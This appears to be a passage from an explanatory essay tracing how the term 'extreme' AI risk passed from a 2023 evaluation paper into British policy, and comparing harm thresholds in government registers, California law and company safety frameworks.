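Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, came closest to the language of the 2023 paper. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". Like Shevlane and colleagues, he used "extreme" for severity alone. But he used it only for loss of control, as the discussion paper did with "catastrophic", and not for the chemical and biological weapons and terrorism he had just mentioned.

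The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) based the summit's scope on the risks that could come from AI's "most potentially dangerous capabilities". The scope covered frontier AI and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excluded low-risk narrow systems and general-purpose models behind the frontier.

The Bletchley declaration changed during drafting. A version that officials circulated in October referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). The final text refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most significant capabilities". Negotiators had made the description of the harm slightly stronger and that of the capabilities more neutral. Both versions use "catastrophic", but the declaration does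 not define it, so dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, could endorse the word without agreeing how many deaths it implied.

### How much came from the 2023 paper?

Several people and organisations behind the 2023 paper also helped with the government's work. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on the panel that reviewed the discussion paper. Shahar Avin and Lewis Ho, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2023 paper, advised on the annex. The government thanked CLTR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center for contributing to *Emerging processes*. It also commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety, for which the Institute provided the secretariat.

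Jade Leung, a co-author, became the Institute's chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Another co-author, Paul Christiano, went to the Institute's American counterpart.

These connections and the similar content make some influence likely. Both the 2023 paper and the Institute's priorities use the label "weapons acquisition". The Institute also hoped that its evaluations would act as an "early warning system", a phrase from the title of Shevlane's post for DeepMind. The second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have long used the phrase for floods, missiles and epidemics.

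But the same ideas were also reaching officials by other routes. Six of the nine practices in *Emerging processes* come from voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. The British papers call a model's ability to copy itself "autonomous replication", whereas Shevlane and colleagues called it "self-proliferation". The discussion paper's section on "autonomous replication and adaptation" cites an August 2023 study by ARC Evals, which had been testing models for this ability since before Shevlane and colleagues' paper appeared. ARC Evals was probably the more direct source for this idea. The overall resemblance shows that the government shared an approach to testing with Shevlane and colleagues, but not how much of it officials took from their paper.

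CLTR, the think tank most committed to the phrase, had little success in persuading the government to use it. In August 2023, it published a briefing for policymakers with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023). The briefing still used the phrase in its note about CLTR, but officials drew on it for other subjects. The discussion paper cites it twice, on biased outputs and the use of AI in consequential decisions, and the annex recommends it as a source on current risks.

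### From safety to security

The Labour government elected in July 2024 renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In announcing the change, the government emphasised "serious" risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change brought the Institute's work closer to the subject of the 2023 paper, because bias had been among the priorities furthest from it. The Institute did not adopt the paper's threshold of scale, since its work included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are serious crimes at any scale. It also kept testing for many of the capabilities it had listed in 2023. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, safeguards and self-replication.

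## How does "extreme" differ from "catastrophic", "existential" and "severe"?

No agreed scale ranks these four words. Under California law, a risk counts as catastrophic at a level of harm far below what Shevlane and colleagues called extreme, and much of what they called extreme is too small to be a global catastrophe under CSER's definition. "Existential" has the most consistent meaning of the four, because it usually depends on whether humanity could recover and has no minimum death toll.

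Some researchers treat "extreme" and "catastrophic" as synonyms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines "catastrophic risk" with the 2023 paper's figures for "extreme": tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers. The 2024 paper also gives an example of what a developer might have to prove before release, which uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths. That is a tenth or less of the death threshold in the paper's definition.

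### Where the definitions start

The National Risk Register, the public version of the British government's classified risk assessment, labels its top level of impact "catastrophic". The top score for deaths starts above 1,000, and the top score for economic cost means tens of billions of pounds. Officials combine these scores with others, such as the score for disruption to essential services.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets the lowest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight,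 or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for assessing such risks, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but it does not ban models that pose them.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The damage figure matches the one in the 2023 paper, but the deaths figure is about a tenth of that paper's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It says that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

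OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company still applied the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. "Critical" describes what a model can do, whereas "severe" describes how much harm could follow, so a model can reach the Critical level before it has harmed anyone.

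Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its "plain meaning", and it deals with California's definition in separate documents. The policy gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It comes closest in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more.

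Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no figures either, but it treats "severe" harm as worse than "significant" harm and sets a separate capability threshold for each. For instance, a model that could help poorly resourced attackers cause significant but not severe harm with a biological weapon would reach the lower threshold and face proportionately lighter requirements.

| Source | Word | Deaths | Economic damage | Force | Is likelihood part of the definition? |
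|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Extreme | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Illustrative | No |
| CSER (Avin and colleagues) | Global catastrophic, the lower part of "extreme" | More than 10 million, or a tenth of humanity | No figure | Illustrative, from the research literature | No |
| National Risk Register | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | Guides government planning | No, scored separately |
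| Anthropic | Catastrophic | No general figure | No figure | Voluntary policy | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Company policy | No, assessed separately |
| Google DeepMind | Severe | No figure | No figure | Company policy | Partly, through "expected harm" |
| Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophic | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Binding law | Partly: the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |

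How a definition treats likelihood matters as much as the figures it uses. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. Shevlane and colleagues would call this an extreme risk, because the attack would be extreme if it happened. But the expected number of extra deaths is only 50 a year. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds at "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could mean either that the expected harm itself must be severe or that severe events must become more likely. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would exclude many of the rare disasters the framework is meant to cover.

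### Two hypothetical disasters

A chemical attack in Britain that killed 3,000 people and cost $20 billion, in which a frontier model gave the attackers expert-level help, would fall well below both figures in the 2023 paper, and CSER would not call it a global catastrophe. But the deaths and the cost would each reach "catastrophic", the top level of the National Risk Register's scales. The attack would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe" on deaths but not on cost. The deaths would be 60 times California's threshold for deaths, and the cost would be 20 times its threshold for damage. Anthropic probably would not call the attack catastrophic, because it would be unlikely to destabilise the world.

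The attack could still count as extreme because of what followed, since Shevlane and colleagues' definition also covers grave disruption of the social and political order, including war between states. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and led to the invasion of Afghanistan. A death toll alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether an event is extreme in their sense, and evaluators who test a model beforehand are unlikely to be able to predict how a government would retaliate.

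Suppose that terrorists use a frontier model to design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills 5 million people worldwide. That is at least fifty times the 2023 paper's figure, so the pandemic is extreme. It is also severe under OpenAI's definition and catastrophic under California's. But the death toll is only half of CSER's lower threshold for a global catastrophe and less than a hundredth of the higher one, which is now about 800 million deaths. Avin and colleagues wrote during Covid-19 that no disaster of the kind they meant had happened in living memory, which suggests that they did not think a pandemic with a few million deaths qualified.

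Anthropic's comparison with Covid-19 leads to a different answer. Countries reported about 7 million Covid deaths, and estimates based on excess mortality are much higher. A pandemic that killed 5 million people would be somewhat smaller but roughly comparable, so a model that could help to design the virus might well cross Anthropic's threshold. The National Risk Register measures harm to the United Kingdom, so the pandemic's score there would depend on how many victims were British.

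The four terms do not form a consistent scale from "severe" up to "existential", because an event can be catastrophic under one definition without being extreme under another. The chemical attack is catastrophic under two official definitions but falls short of the 2023 paper's figures for extreme risk. The pandemic meets that paper's figures but is not a global catastrophe under CSER's definition. The paper's figure for deaths, taken as 10,000, compares with 10 million for CSER's lower threshold and 50 for California's.

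The definitions differ largely because they serve different purposes. CSER was defining a field of research into threats to humanity. The register helps officials compare dangers to one country, where a thousand deaths is a national disaster. California's legislators were deciding which risks companies must assess in public. A low threshold is sensible for a duty that is mostly planning and disclosure, but it would be much harder to justify for a ban. Conclusions drawn in one setting don't necessarily hold in another. For example, a company that reports no unacceptable catastrophic risk under its own policy has not shown that it meets California's standard.

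### Why "extreme"?

Shevlane and colleagues defined "extreme" in 2023 but did not say why they preferred it to "catastrophic". The closest thing to a stated reason comes from CSER, which had earlier used "extreme" to cover both global catastrophic and existential risks because both are hard to assess. Any further explanation of the 2023 choice is inference, and three explanations are plausible.

The text best supports reading "extreme" as a way to separate a new kind of test from existing ones. Developers already tested models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the reproduction of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed "extending this toolbox" to harms that would be "*extreme in scale*" (emphasis in original). They also contrasted their approach with the draft EU AI Act, which classed certain uses of AI, such as those in particular sectors, as "high-risk".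 They argued that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a use that looked harmless. "High-risk" already had a legal meaning tied to uses, so a different word was convenient, though they did not give this as a reason.

Another possibility is that the word let Shevlane and colleagues describe very large harms without asserting that AI might cause human extinction. Their definition fits this reading, since 20,000 deaths would satisfy it, but it also covers extinction. They cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk for their example of widespread disempowerment. Less than a week after the paper appeared, co-author Yoshua Bengio also signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The word probably helped 21 people with different views to sign one paper,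 but there is no direct evidence that they chose it for that purpose.

The third reading is that "extreme" was a convenient group name for officials, who could plan for catastrophic and existential risks without first deciding which was which. This explains the British usage of 2020–21 well, but the 2023 paper much less well. CSER's two categories together would cover only risks of 10 million deaths or more, while the paper's "extreme" category starts at tens of thousands. If the authors who knew the older usage suggested the word, its meaning changed in the paper.

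### Use beyond Britain

The phrase reached a wider scientific audience in May 2024, when Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks* uses the term more broadly than the 2023 paper did. It covers large-scale social harms as well as malicious use and loss of control, and warns that unchecked AI development could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The word "extreme" was added to the title during revision, as an earlier version was released in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*.

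A month earlier, four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had used the phrase more narrowly. Their framework for mitigating extreme AI risks concentrated on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models. In the *Science* paper, the term also covered social upheaval and machines beyond human control.

AI companies mostly settled on words other than "extreme". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to publish policies on "severe" risks, which probably did much to spread that term. Among the twelve such policies that METR compared in December 2025, Amazon's refers to "severe public safety risks" and Meta's to a "catastrophic outcome". METR's summary uses "severe or catastrophic harm" without distinguishing the two. Even Google DeepMind, where the 2023 paper's lead author worked,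 calls its threshold "severe".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, sorts risks by how they arise rather than by how large they are. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Governments can still agree that someone might use a model to build a weapon, even if they disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe.

### Objections to the term

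One objection to "extreme" is that it is vague. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for more precision, though they did not criticise the word itself. They said developers should state how much risk is too much, in terms of both likelihood and severity, and use that to help decide which capabilities call for safeguards. They also acknowledged that estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough to rely on heavily.

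Their proposal would be a better basis for decisions than "extreme". But rough figures were good enough for a paper meant to start a line of research, since a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would look much the same whether the threshold was 10,000 deaths or 50,000. Exact numbers also leave much unsettled. California's figure of 50 people is clear, but a court would still have to decide whether a model had "materially" contributed to their deaths.

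Others worry that mild language hides the possibility of extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear AI could kill everyone should say so plainly, because officials take a frank warning more seriously than a diluted one. He was criticising timid communication in general, but his argument has some force against "extreme", since the senators' framework for extreme risks dealt mainly with weapons. Still, "extreme" is the more accurate word for much of what evaluators test. A cyberattack that blacked out several cities would be a disaster, but it would not threaten the species, so calling it existential would be false. The article in *Science* also uses "extreme" in its title and still discusses extinction in the text.

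The opposite worry is that talk of enormous future harms diverts attention from present ones. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploitation of workers and concentration of power. They wrote two months before the 2023 paper, so they were not addressing its vocabulary, but "extreme" is open to the same objection because it ranks harms by size.

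The best evidence on public attention goes against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about them, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether the two compete for budgets or skilled staff time, which are limited. The British institute's decision in 2025 to stop focusing on bias suggests that governments do sometimes choose between them.

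In CSER's evidence to the Lords, Avin and colleagues replied differently, arguing that global injustice itself drives extreme risk because it worsens hazards such as climate change and conflict and makes societies more vulnerable to them. They also warned that growing inequality could cause efforts to reduce extreme risks to fail. On this view, addressing some present harms also helps to address extreme ones. The argument is more convincing for inequality and conflict between states than for harms such as a biased hiring tool.

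Gradual harm is a harder problem. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Avin and colleagues at CSER had already allowed for gradual harm. They thought it unhelpful to ask whether heat stress or rising seas were "extreme enough" on their own, and preferred to ask how they combined with food shortages and conflict. The 2023 paper does not require a sudden event either, although its tests would miss most structural harm.

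Kasirzadeh's argument is a stronger objection to some of the definitions that companies and legislators now use. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if, among other criteria, the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. California's law counts deaths, serious injuries and damage only if they come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in thirty separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 1,200 people would die, but no attack would reach the law's threshold unless enough survivors were seriously injured.
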